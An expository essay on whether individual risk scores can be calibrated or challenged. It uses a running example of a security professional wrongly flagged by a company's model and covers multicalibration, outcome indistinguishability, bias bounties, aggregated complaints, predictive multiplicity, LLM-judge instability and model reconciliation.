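The company can estimate a the rate of malicious users in a group much more precisely. If it investigates 10,000 users with a score of 0.10 and finds that 1,000 are malicious, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.094 to 0.106.

This works because 10,000 people share a score. Many models give almost everyone a slightly different score, such as 0.10382, so each score may belong to only one person. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that a method for correcting scores can guarantee calibration for every population, even with unlimited data, only if the corrected scores take values that could be written out in a list, which rules out scores that fill a whole interval.

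The usual solution is to sort scores into bins. The company might put all scores between 0.05 and 0.15 into one bin and replace each with the rate it has observed there. Two popular alternatives, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, adjust scores along a smooth curve, so scores that differed before still differ afterward. These methods therefore can't have this guarantee, though they may work well on particular data.

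Gupta and colleagues also prove that a score is perfectly calibrated if and only if people can be sorted into groups so that each person's score equals the average outcome in their group. The sorting can be as coarse as a single group containing everyone. A guarantee of calibration therefore does not solve the reference class problem. Choosing the width of the bins again involves a tradeoff, since wider bins give more precise averages but group together people who are less alike.

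### Forecasts with added randomness

Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, looked for a guarantee that holds for each individual. They studied forecasts of numerical outcomes, such as a borrower's creditworthiness, that assign probabilities to all possible values. A forecaster is individually calibrated if, for every borrower, the outcome has a 50% chance of falling below the forecast's median, a 10% chance of falling below its tenth percentile, and so on.

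No test can verify that a deterministic forecaster, which always gives the same forecast for the same data, is calibrated for each individual. Suppose such a forecaster passes some test with a certain probability. Now imagine populations in which a random draw from the original distribution has fixed each borrower's outcome in advance. Averaged over all possible draws, the data have the same distribution as before. So for at least one set of draws, the forecaster passes at least as often as it did originally, even though it is now badly wrong about every borrower, because it spreads its probability over many values when only one is possible. Therefore no training method can guarantee individual calibration either, since such a guarantee would amount to a test.

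A randomised forecaster avoids the problem by adding its own randomness. Suppose a borrower's creditworthiness is 600. A deterministic forecaster that gives her a median of 550 will underestimate her every time, whereas a randomised one might give 550 on one occasion and 650 on another, so that half of its medians are too low and half are too high. More precisely, it draws a random percentage, say 30%, and should then give a forecast whose 30th percentile is the borrower's actual outcome. One outcome per borrower is enough to measure how close the forecast came, so ordinary test data can verify the method.

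A forecaster can also pass this check with forecasts too wide to be useful, so the training must also reward narrow ones. In an experiment on neighbourhood crime rates, Zhao and colleagues found that putting more weight on individual calibration generally improved calibration in the worst-served groups and made the forecasts less precise. They also simulated a bank, which did better with individually calibrated forecasts when customers exploited its mistakes, and worse when customers applied at random.

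The borrower benefits because the forecaster isn't always wrong about her in the same direction. But she may get only one draw, and averaging many draws to remove the luck also removes the guarantee. Two borrowers with identical data can get different decisions, and one who is refused could fairly ask for another draw. The guarantee seems more useful to a bank with thousands of customers, or to someone whom the bank scores every month. It doesn't help Mara, because Zhao and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work.

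### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The impossibility proofs depend on allowing any population, including ones in which people with almost identical records have completely different probabilities. Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, rule out such populations by assuming, along with some milder conditions, that the percentiles of the outcome change only gradually as people's features change. Their method estimates a percentile for one person from a model's errors for people with similar features. They prove that these estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

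Liu and colleagues argue that Zhao and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it uses populations in which each outcome is certain. This reply is weaker than it looks, since Zhao and colleagues note that the proof would also work for outcomes with a small enough spread. Liu and colleagues' result depends mainly on the assumption of gradual change, and they show that without it the estimates can improve arbitrarily slowly.

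The assumption also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, halving the typical error takes 8 times as much data with one feature, 4,096 times as much with ten, and about 4 million times as much with twenty. Barber gives the same rate for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from similar cases. And the assumption may be false for Mara, because an attacker who copies a researcher's working habits could have a record nearly the same as hers.

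Other statisticians have kept the guarantee distribution-free but weakened it. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, consider how often ranges miss in each neighbourhood of similar people. Their method can limit the root mean square of these miss rates instead of the average, which gives more weight to neighbourhoods with high miss rates. With a 5% limit, at most one neighbourhood in 16 can have a miss rate of 20% or more, whereas a 5% limit on the average would allow one in four. The guarantee holds exactly for any amount of data, but a person can't tell whether she is in a neighbourhood with a high miss rate.

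Some questions are about the difference an action would make to one person, such as how much a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure compared with no drug. These are harder still, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. Tao, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects*, prove that even marginal coverage then requires ranges of infinite average length. The missing outcomes could make the drug's effect any number without changing the data. Tao and colleagues get useful ranges by assuming, among other things, that the two outcomes are independent given the patient's features. No data could confirm that assumption, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient.

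### The dispute over one offender's margin of error

Forensic psychologists had already argued about how uncertain one person's probability is. In 2007, Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke criticised tools such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories of risk. The fifth category contained 116 offenders, 35% of whom committed another violent act. Hart and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.44 for the group's risk, and 0.03 to 0.91 for the risk of an individual in it. They concluded that such tools were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

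Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, replied that the second interval is a mistake. Both intervals come from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927 for estimating a proportion from a sample. With a rate of 0.35, it gives 0.27 to 0.44 for a sample of 116 and 0.03 to 0.91 for a sample of 1. But a sample of one person can't have a reoffending rate of 35%. If he doesn't reoffend, the formula gives 0 to 0.79, and if he does, it gives 0.21 to 1. And when a court wants to know a new offender's risk, his outcome hasn't been observed yet.

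Imrey and Dawid distinguish group risk, individualised risk, individual risk and outcome, which the dispute had mixed up. The group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. An individualised risk, which is what the tool estimates, is the risk of a group of people who resemble the offender. His individual risk may be different, and even someone who knew it exactly could not say whether he would reoffend.

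To give an interval for individual risks, one needs to know how much they vary within the group. The offenders in the fifth category could all have a risk of 0.35, in which case 0.27 to 0.44 is a reasonable interval for each of them. Half could instead have a risk of 0.20 and half 0.50, or 35% could be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. The group's risk is 0.35 in every case, and one can't tell which is true from the outcomes of the 116 offenders. An interval of 0.03 to 0.91 doesn't describe any of these possibilities.

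Imrey and Dawid are right about the calculation, but Hart and colleagues had a point that the group's margin of error isn't the individual's. If everyone's probability is 0.35, Barber's later formula gives a distribution-free 95% range with an average width of at least 0.93, compared with 0.88 for Hart and colleagues' range. Barber's result applies when "his risk" means his risk given a detailed record that nobody else shares. If it means his risk given only his category, the 116 offenders share his record, and the interval of 0.27 to 0.44 is the right one. With four times as many offenders, that interval would be about half as wide. Dawid similarly says of this tool that the category's reoffending rate is the individual risk for a forecaster who knows only the category.

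A probability with a wide margin can still be useful. Imrey and Dawid observe that if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder in the next week, we would at least consider acting, even though the 50% was only an estimate and we could not predict whether the attempt would happen.

### What remains open to challenge

The proofs prevent Mara from establishing that her true probability is 0.02 and the company from establishing that it is 0.10. If the company claims to know her probability to within a few hundredths, she can ask what assumption makes that possible and why anyone should believe it holds for users like her. The proofs don't stop her from showing that she is harmless, since they concern her probability and not what she has done.

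She can also challenge the score with a better forecast. Roth and colleagues point out that someone who believes every day has a 50% chance of rain would have to give up that belief if they met a forecaster who reliably did better on new days. The usual measure is squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a tenth of users are malicious, a score of 0.10 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.09. A model that gives hobbyists 0.18 and professionals 0.02, their actual rates, lowers the average to about 0.084. If that advantage holds up on new users, the company can no longer claim that 0.10 is right for everyone, but this doesn't show that 0.02 is right for Mara.

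## Testing a score through groups: multicalibration

A model that gives professionals 0.02 is better than one that gives everyone 0.10, but the company learns this only if somebody thinks to compare professionals with other users. Multicalibration makes the search systematic by covering many overlapping groups, so Mara can count as a professional, a long-standing customer and a user in her thirties all at once. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination that arises in training, along with an algorithm that corrects an existing score.

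The definition of multicalibration starts with a collection of groups and a tolerance, say 0.01. Among people in any group who have the same score, such as professionals with a score of 0.10, the share who turn out to be malicious may differ from that score by at most 0.01. The definition also lets the developer ignore up to 1% of each group, since some scores will have too few people to measure. So 20 people in a group of 2,000 could have badly wrong scores without the group failing the test.

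### How the algorithm works

The algorithm can start from any score and needs past cases with known outcomes.

1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, such as 0.095 to 0.105, so that enough people share each one.
2. Look for a group whose members in some bin have an average score that differs from their actual rate by more than the tolerance. Skip any combination of group and bin with too few people in it.
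3. Shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the difference.
4. Start again with the new scores, and stop when a full pass finds nothing to correct.

Each correction lowers the average squared error. If the scores in a set of people are too low by d on average, the correction raises each score by d. This changes a person's squared error by 2d(s − y) + d², where s is their original score and y is their outcome. Since s − y averages −d across the set, the average change is −2d² + d² = −d². If the set is a share w of all users, the average squared error over all users falls by wd². The same holds for scores that are too high, with d negative.

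The process has to stop because squared error can't fall below zero. A calibrated score of 0.10 for everyone starts with an average squared error of 0.09. If the company corrects only sets that contain at least 1% of users and are off by at least 0.01, each correction reduces that error by at least 0.000001, so there can be at most 90,000 corrections. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups in the collection.

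The company has to estimate the rates from data, so its corrections won't be exact. They still lower the squared error as long as each estimate is closer to the true rate than the old average score was.

### Who gains and who loses in Mara's case

As before, 1,000 of the 10,000 people with a score of 0.10 are malicious. This time, suppose only 2,000 of the 10,000 are security professionals, and 40 of those professionals are malicious. The algorithm first checks all 10,000 people and finds that their score matches the 10% rate. It then checks the professionals, finds a rate of 2%, and lowers their scores to 0.02. That leaves 8,000 people at 0.10, of whom 960, or 12%, are malicious. On the next pass, the algorithm raises their scores to 0.12.

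The two corrections lower the squared error only from 0.09 to 0.0884, but they change the decision for 2,000 people. With a threshold of 0.05, all 2,000 professionals get their accounts back, including 1,960 harmless people, Mara among them, and 40 attackers. If missing an attacker is as bad as wrongly restricting nineteen people, the company accepts harm equal to 760 wrongful restrictions to avoid 1,960.

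The other 8,000 users were already above the threshold and stay restricted. Of these, 7,040 are harmless, and their scores have gone up although nothing about them has changed. If the company also permanently closes accounts that score above 0.11, all 8,000 lose theirs because the professionals no longer bring down the average.

Attackers now have a reason to call themselves security professionals. If 64 of the 960 did so, more than 5% of the group would be malicious, and after the next correction the company would restrict Mara again. A profession that the company has verified is therefore a safer basis for a group than one that users type into a form.

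Adding groups can also hurt Mara. Suppose 100 of the professionals are also long-standing customers, and 10 of those 100 are malicious. Once the professionals have a score of 0.02, the long-standing customers with that score are exactly these 100 people. Because 10% of them are malicious, the algorithm raises their score back to 0.10, even though nobody listed the overlap as a group. If Mara is one of them, the company restricts her again and has a better reason than before.

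### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) offer another way to understand what it means for a score to pass such tests. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files, each marked with an outcome. The outcomes are either the real ones or ones drawn at random from the program's predictions, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being marked as surviving. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a specified collection can distinguish the real outcomes from the simulated ones, up to a small tolerance.

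An auditor of Mara's company could count the files that belong to a professional and are marked "malicious". The real files of the 10,000 users include 40 of these, or 0.4%. Files simulated from a score of 0.10 for everyone would include about 200, or 2%. The auditor can use this difference to tell the real files from the simulated ones, so the score fails. Files simulated from the corrected scores would include about 0.4%, the same as the real files.

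The strength of the tests depends on what the auditor can see. If auditors see files and outcomes but no predictions, they can check only whether the average prediction is right for each group, which is called multi-accuracy. Dwork and colleagues prove that when auditors also see the prediction for each file, passing their tests is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related collection of groups. Auditors might also be able to submit files they invented to the program, or read its code.

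An auditor who can submit invented files can run much stronger tests with the same computing power, because they can use the program's answers to easier cases to check its answers to harder ones. Under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard, any program that passes these tests must, in some situations, be far more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk tools, such as those courts use, should at least be able to query the tools, not just see their past predictions.

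A score can pass all of these tests and still be wrong about individuals. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would detect. The score of 0.10 for everyone in the world of the dice is an example.

### Groups that the tests can't reach

Any imperfect score will fail for some group, such as the people it gets wrong. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) question whether testing such groups is meaningful. For instance, the company could correct the scores of the harmless users at 0.10 only if it already knew who they were.

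The collection can therefore include only groups that the company can identify from its records. If the records have no field for profession, the algorithm can't find the 2% rate among professionals unless something else on file, such as an employer's email domain, identifies them. Hu's objection to relying on calibration in chosen groups still applies to every group outside the collection.

Groups also have to be large enough to measure. Suppose Mara points out that 20 researchers at her firm have a score of 0.10 and all of them are harmless. Their scores look too high by 0.10, a bigger error than the 0.08 for professionals as a whole. But if 10% of such people were malicious, a group of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing none. If an auditor checked 100 groups of 20 for whom 0.10 was the correct score, about twelve would by chance contain nobody malicious and look wrongly scored.

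In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) deal with this by comparing each group's calibration error with the standard deviation that chance would produce in a group of that size if the scores were right. For the 2,000 professionals, the error is about 12 times this amount. For Mara's 20 colleagues it is 1.5 times, which is no more than a perfectly calibrated score would typically show on this measure. They then report the worst group. They can also generate the groups automatically, by repeatedly choosing a recorded feature at random and splitting users at its middle value until about ten users remain. In their experiments, the measure was mostly noise without the adjustment for group size.

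### Whether the correction helps in practice

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five were tables of records, on subjects such as income and credit, and the other four contained text or images. For each dataset they defined between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group on cases not used in training.

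On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated within groups too, and the extra correction rarely helped. In data from a survey of medical spending, the worst-group error of a logistic regression rose from 0.083 to 0.104 after correction with the 2018 algorithm. Badly calibrated models gained more. The error of a simple naive Bayes classifier fell from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, a standard method that fits a single rising curve to everyone's scores and ignores groups, alone reduced it to 0.122.

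The 2018 algorithm did better on text and images, where it lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a model that classified images of tissue. But the developer has to hold back data for the correction that could have gone into training. On mortgage data, the split that gave the lowest worst-group error reduced accuracy by about 2%.

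These results suggest that an overseer should check whether a group's scores are wrong before demanding a correction. They don't show that a model calibrated overall is also calibrated for professionals like Mara. Hansen and colleagues mostly chose groups by attributes such as race, sex and age, and a model can be calibrated for all of those groups but not for a particular profession.

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta that doesn't need a list of groups. The developer names features, such as age and country, and the method trains decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the predictions are too high or too low. It corrects those predictions, searches again with the new scores, and stops when the error on held-back cases no longer falls. It also avoids sorting scores into bins at every step, a practice that *Augmented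 Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies as one reason other algorithms are hard to use.

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with the 2018 algorithm on eleven public datasets. Across a large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, and the 2018 algorithm reduced it by 1.4%. Across a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the 2018 algorithm by 36%, although only the 2018 algorithm had been given the list.

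Meta also uses MCGrad on hundreds of models in its products. In live comparisons on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, MCGrad improved log loss, a measure of accuracy that heavily penalises confident mistakes, for 88.7% of them. But in a second evaluation of 65 models, overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for about a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst results and attributed most to staff mistakes, such as training and testing a model on different populations.

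The results from Meta's products are good evidence that it is practical for companies to make this kind of correction, and that it usually improves predictions. But the results measure accuracy and calibration across all of a model's cases, so they don't show how much the correction helped any particular group.

### Correcting a language model's judgments

If the system that scored Mara is a language model that reads her conversations, its mistakes could depend on features of the text that nobody has recorded as a field, such as how much jargon she uses. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026) applies multicalibration to a related problem, in which a language model judges which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges can favour an answer because of its position or length, or because a model from the same family wrote it.

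The method, CaLLM, gives MCGrad the judge's stated confidence and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text). In tests on five datasets, it reduced the calibration error associated with position by a median of 64%, with length by 60% and with model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average.

CaLLM did this without any information about the biases, but adding some helped. When the researchers added labels showing which answer was longer, the remaining error for length fell by a further 32% on average. This is encouraging for someone in Mara's position, because a complaint can identify a group that an automatic search would only partly detect. However, the method needs plenty of data. With the labels, the error for position was 2.6% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 12.5% on one with 709.

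### What it takes to check someone else's score

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) calculates how much data multicalibration requires. Learning a score with a total error of ε across all score levels takes a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. Earlier algorithms that could handle collections of groups too large to list needed at least 1/ε⁷, so halving the error took at least 128 times as many. Okoroafor's algorithm also handles such collections but needs only about 1/ε³.

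A regulator usually has a different task, measuring the error of a score that a company has already built. Okoroafor proves that this can be harder than learning a good score from scratch. For some collections of groups, no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the multicalibration error of a given score, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The difficulty comes from the computation rather than a lack of data. A group's scores may be too high at some levels and too low at others, and the regulator has to find the group for which these errors add up to the most.

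A regulator can get around this in two ways. It can name a short list of groups and count the outcomes in each, or it can use a stricter measure, swap multicalibration error, which allows a different group at each score level. Okoroafor gives a method that estimates this error efficiently whenever one can efficiently search the collection for the group that best fits a set of data. A score that does well on the stricter measure also does well on the ordinary one.

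All these methods need outcomes, and Mara's company may not know which of its users were malicious. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) examines whether weak labels, which carry only partial information about the true outcomes, can be used instead. Its first experiment uses artificial data with a known relation between the weak labels and the true outcomes. The results matched the theory behind the method, which predicts that four times as much data will halve the error of the estimates.

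The company's weak labels are its past bans, and it doesn't know how they relate to the truth. Suppose its staff are suspicious of anyone who handles malicious code and have banned 10% of the professionals, when only 2% are malicious. A score of 0.10 would look perfectly calibrated for professionals when tested against bans, so the algorithm wouldn't correct it.

### How one complaint becomes a group test

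Mara says she studies malicious software for a living and the company has mistaken her for an attacker. To test her complaint with these methods, someone has to turn it into a claim about a group, for example that scores are too high for security professionals.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes paying outsiders to submit claims of this kind, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Each claim consists of a group and a model that predicts better for it. Mara could submit the group of security professionals and a model that always predicts 0.02. The organiser uses held-back cases to check whether the new model has a lower error in that group. Requiring a better model rules out claims about groups that are simply hard to predict, such as photographs of partly hidden faces in a face recognition system.

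If the claim passes, the system uses the new model for the group and the old one for everyone else. Later updates can't raise the group's error by much. The payment is proportional to the group's size times the improvement. Because the overall error can only fall so far, the organiser can calculate the maximum total cost in advance. Mara's claim would lower the squared error by 0.0064 for 2,000 of the 10,000 users. The other 8,000 would keep their score of 0.10 until someone submitted a claim that it should be 0.12.

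Someone who submits enough claims will eventually find one that passes by luck, so Globus-Harris and colleagues adjust the check to prevent this. They tried the framework on census data and in an event with an undergraduate class. They acknowledge that it can't correct errors that come from the data, such as when the company has hardly any professionals in its records or never recorded what distinguishes the harmless ones. But if many people search and a group's error stays high, that is a sign the company needs better data on the group.

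A public bounty would be awkward for a system that looks for attackers. Participants would need examples of users with known outcomes, which are private, and attackers could join to learn which groups get low scores. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) also reports a concern from earlier research that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results. The earlier research recommended that communities own the bounties instead.

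Most people with a complaint have neither the data nor the skills to submit a model. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework in which they only have to report what happened to them. The operator of the reporting database then tests whether some group suffers more than its share of harm.

Suppose security professionals are 2% of all the company's users. Of the 9,000 harmless people whom the company restricts at a score of 0.10, 1,960 are professionals, or 22%. If harmless people complain equally often, professionals will file about 22 of every 100 complaints, compared with the 2 we would expect from their share of users. This pattern could appear within the first 20 complaints. If professionals filed 2% of complaints, the chance that they would file four or more of the first 20 is only about 0.06%. An analyst who looked at 100 groups would have to allow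 for the chance, which could be as high as 6%, that at least one group would show something this unusual by chance alone.

Pooled complaints are weaker evidence than a count of outcomes. Professionals may complain more because they know how to, or because losing an account hurts them more. Attackers can complain too. So a pattern like this is a reason to investigate the scores of professionals, but investigators still have to find out how many of them are malicious.

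*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems have had little effect because nobody designed them to combine reports. An organisation can resolve each incident without noticing what they have in common. In the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, by contrast, the pattern across reports matters, not any individual report. If Mara's company restored the account of every professional who complained but changed nothing else, it would keep restricting other professionals' accounts at the same rate.

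### What an overseer can do that Mara can't

An overseer with authority over the company can get outcomes that Mara cannot collect. The company presumably investigates the users it already suspects, so professionals will look more dangerous in its files than they are. An overseer can instead require it to investigate a random sample of professionals with a score of 0.10. If the company investigates 200 and finds 4 malicious, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.8% to 5.0%, which just reaches the threshold. If it investigates 500 and finds 10, the interval is 1.1% to 3.6%. This is entirely below the threshold, so the company can no longer justify the restriction by the rate among professionals with this score.

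The overseer can also query the system by submitting a copy of Mara's file with only the profession changed and checking whether the score changes. If it doesn't, the system probably doesn't use her profession, at least for files like hers. Mara could try something similar only by opening more accounts, which might look suspicious.

Mara can suggest testing security professionals as a group and explain why the usual warning signs mean less in their case. If the test confirms this, the overseer can require the company to correct the scores of all 2,000 professionals, including those who never complained.

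## Testing a score with a rival model

A group test can find errors only in groups that someone names or an algorithm searches, and Mara may not know what she has in common with other people the company misjudges. Another way to look for errors is to compare the company's model with a second model that is about as accurate. If the two give many of the same people very different scores, at least one must be wrong about those people on average, and outcome data can show which.

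### How often similar models disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of predictive multiplicity. Both compare a baseline model with every rival of the same type that is almost as accurate, for example with an error rate at most one percentage point higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one of these rivals contradicts the baseline's prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single rival. In the paper's artificial example of 100 cases, four models are equally accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 cases. Discrepancy is therefore 50%, while ambiguity is 100% because every case gets conflicting predictions from some pair of models.

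They also measured ambiguity and discrepancy on 5,380 defendants from the COMPAS data. The best linear model misclassified about a third of them. Among linear models whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, ambiguity was 73% for African-Americans and 37% for white people.

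These are older results about simple models. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 random forests, a more flexible type of model, on random resamples of the same COMPAS data. They measured each person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about that person, which is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency of about 0.5, so the predictions about them were essentially arbitrary.

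Cooper and colleagues propose that a system should make no prediction when self-consistency is low, for example below 0.75. On a standard income dataset, the models' error rate was close to 40% for the people this rule excluded and 8% for everyone else. On COMPAS, though, the rule would exclude almost half of all defendants. It would also exclude Mara, whose self-consistency is about 0.52 if the company's models split 60 to 40 over her.

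A more recent study, Singh and Castillo's *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), found much less disagreement. It examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 possible replacements with similar accuracy. On average, two of these models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. The models weighted the same facts quite differently but mostly made mistakes about the same people. They disagreed mainly about people close to the threshold.

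The 91% and the 44% aren't directly comparable. Singh and Castillo's figure describes a typical pair of models, while Marx and colleagues counted everyone for whom a search could find even one rival model that disagreed. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 models with standard software, that share fell from 44% to 10%. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and required each risk factor to affect predictions in a sensible direction, which they think may have reduced disagreement. If Mara's company tells her that its models agree about 95% of users, she should ask how it produced the models.

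Counting changed predictions also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) measured the range of risk estimates that competing models give each person and found that these estimates can vary substantially. A range of 0.04 to 0.06 and a range of 0.01 to 0.30 both include Mara's threshold, but the second shows much more uncertainty about her risk.

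### Models that disagree with themselves

If the company's system is a language model that reads Mara's conversations, running it twice on the same conversations may reveal disagreement without a second model. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged which of two fixed answers was better for each of 500 prompts, at temperature zero, a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Running the same test again changed the result (a win, a tie or a loss) for 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

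Changing the instructions altered more results. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of results differed from those in the original setup. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions, 41.6% differed, mostly because the judge called more ties. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same result in all 17 runs. Rerunning the judge with the original instructions changed 43% of exact ties, but only about 5% of results with a strong preference.

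A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. When Yorke reran the setups without reasoning, only 2% to 7% of their results changed, yet they disagreed with the original setup on 38% to 47% of prompts. Wherever one of them disagreed with the original, at least one of the two was wrong.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons, and the verdict varied between runs on ten of the comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 runs.

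These studies are about judging answers, and newer models that score people may be more or less stable. But the company could cheaply run its system on Mara's file 11 times. If some scores are above 0.05 and others below, the company has no reason to prefer the run that led to the restriction, because the model, the instructions and the file were the same each time.

### How reconciliation works

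Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong. Roth and colleagues propose a procedure called reconciliation that uses the disagreement to find out. Suppose model A is the company's and model B is a rival.

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than a chosen gap, such as 0.05. If they make up less than a chosen share of users, such as 10%, stop.
2. Split these people into those for whom A's score is higher and those for whom B's is higher.
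3. In each part, compare both models' average scores with the actual rate, using fresh cases that nobody used to train either model.
4. Find the largest error, counting both its size and the number of people it affects. Shift that model's scores in that part by the difference, and go back to step 1.

Suppose model A gives a score of 0.10 to a region of 2,000 people that includes Mara, and model B gives them 0.03. New data show that 40 of them are malicious, a rate of 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.003. A's score is more than 25 standard errors too high. The data refute A, so its score for the region moves to 0.02 and Mara gets her account back.

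This region contains the people the two models disagree about, so nobody had to name it in advance. The 2,000 people might turn out to be mostly security professionals whom B identified from their email addresses, but the test works even if nobody finds out what they have in common.

B's score of 0.03 is about three standard errors above the actual rate, so it is probably a little too high as well. But the two models now differ by only 0.01 in this region, so the procedure does not correct B. Roth and colleagues stress that they guarantee that the models will agree, not that they will be right. Each correction makes a model more accurate, but the corrections stop once the models agree, even if both are still wrong.

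The result can also go against Mara. If the fresh data had shown a rate of 0.09, that would have refuted B, and the company would have had better evidence than before for restricting her.

### The limit on rounds and the data required

When the models disagree by a large amount, at least one must be wrong. If A's score is more than 0.05 above B's for everyone in a part, their averages also differ by more than 0.05, so the actual rate can't be within 0.025 of both. When the models disagree about at least 10% of users, one of the two parts contains at least 5% of users. As with multicalibration, correcting the wrong model lowers its squared error by the share of users in that part times the square of the gap between its average score and the actual rate. Here that is at least 0.05 × 0.025², or about 0.00003. Roth and colleagues guarantee half of that, to allow for rounding.

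This limits the number of rounds to 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two models' starting squared errors, where α is the chosen share and ε is the chosen gap. With a share of 10%, a gap of 0.05 and starting errors of 0.09 each, the limit is about 11,500 rounds. The real number could be far smaller. If the 2,000 people in the example are a fifth of all those scored, correcting A lowers its squared error by 0.00128, about 80 times the guaranteed minimum.

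This seems to conflict with studies that found many equally accurate models with different predictions. Roth and colleagues explain that those studies compared models of a fixed type, such as linear ones, whereas a corrected model can take any form. Wide disagreement between two equally accurate models is therefore evidence that someone could build a more accurate one.

The number of cases required grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), so halving the share α takes eight times as many cases and halving the gap ε takes four times as many. The number doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how many facts they use about each person. Roth and colleagues call it "remarkably small", because even estimating the rate in a single group of share α takes about 1/(αε²) cases.

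But the constants in their theorem are large. The formula requires more than 100 million cases to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the two models end up within 0.05 of each other for at least 80% of users. This figure allows for the worst case, in which thousands of rounds reuse the same data. A single round needs far fewer cases. If the company investigated a random 500 of the 2,000 people and found the same rate of 2%, A's score would still be about 13 standard errors too high.

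Roth and colleagues also describe how a company could handle many challenges without collecting new data for each one. It keeps one set of test cases and adds a little random noise to the results, so that challengers can't tailor their claims to those cases. The number of challenges the set can support grows exponentially with its size. A challenge can concern any group, whether or not it came from a rival model, and it succeeds if the group's share of users multiplied by the error in its average score exceeds a limit. With eight times as many test cases, the company can halve this limit. A challenge about Mara alone would still fail, because one person is too small a share of users.

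### The people the models still disagree about

Suppose reconciliation ends with two models whose scores are within 0.01 of each other for 99% of people. Roth and colleagues imagine someone called Kasey who is in the other 1%, and ask why he should care that the models agree about almost everyone else. They can't tell him his true probability, but because few people are in his position, they think it is practical for an institution to offer him either a review by a panel of experts or whichever score is more favourable to him.

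The second remedy would do Mara's company fairly little harm. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users with a score of 0.10 are in Kasey's position, 10 of them are malicious, and the more favourable score is always below the threshold. The company would lift the restrictions on 90 harmless users and 10 attackers. If letting in one attacker is as bad as nineteen wrongful restrictions, the net harm equals 100 wrongful restrictions, compared with the 9,000 the company already accepts at this score. If fewer than 5 of the 100 were malicious, the remedy would do more good than harm.

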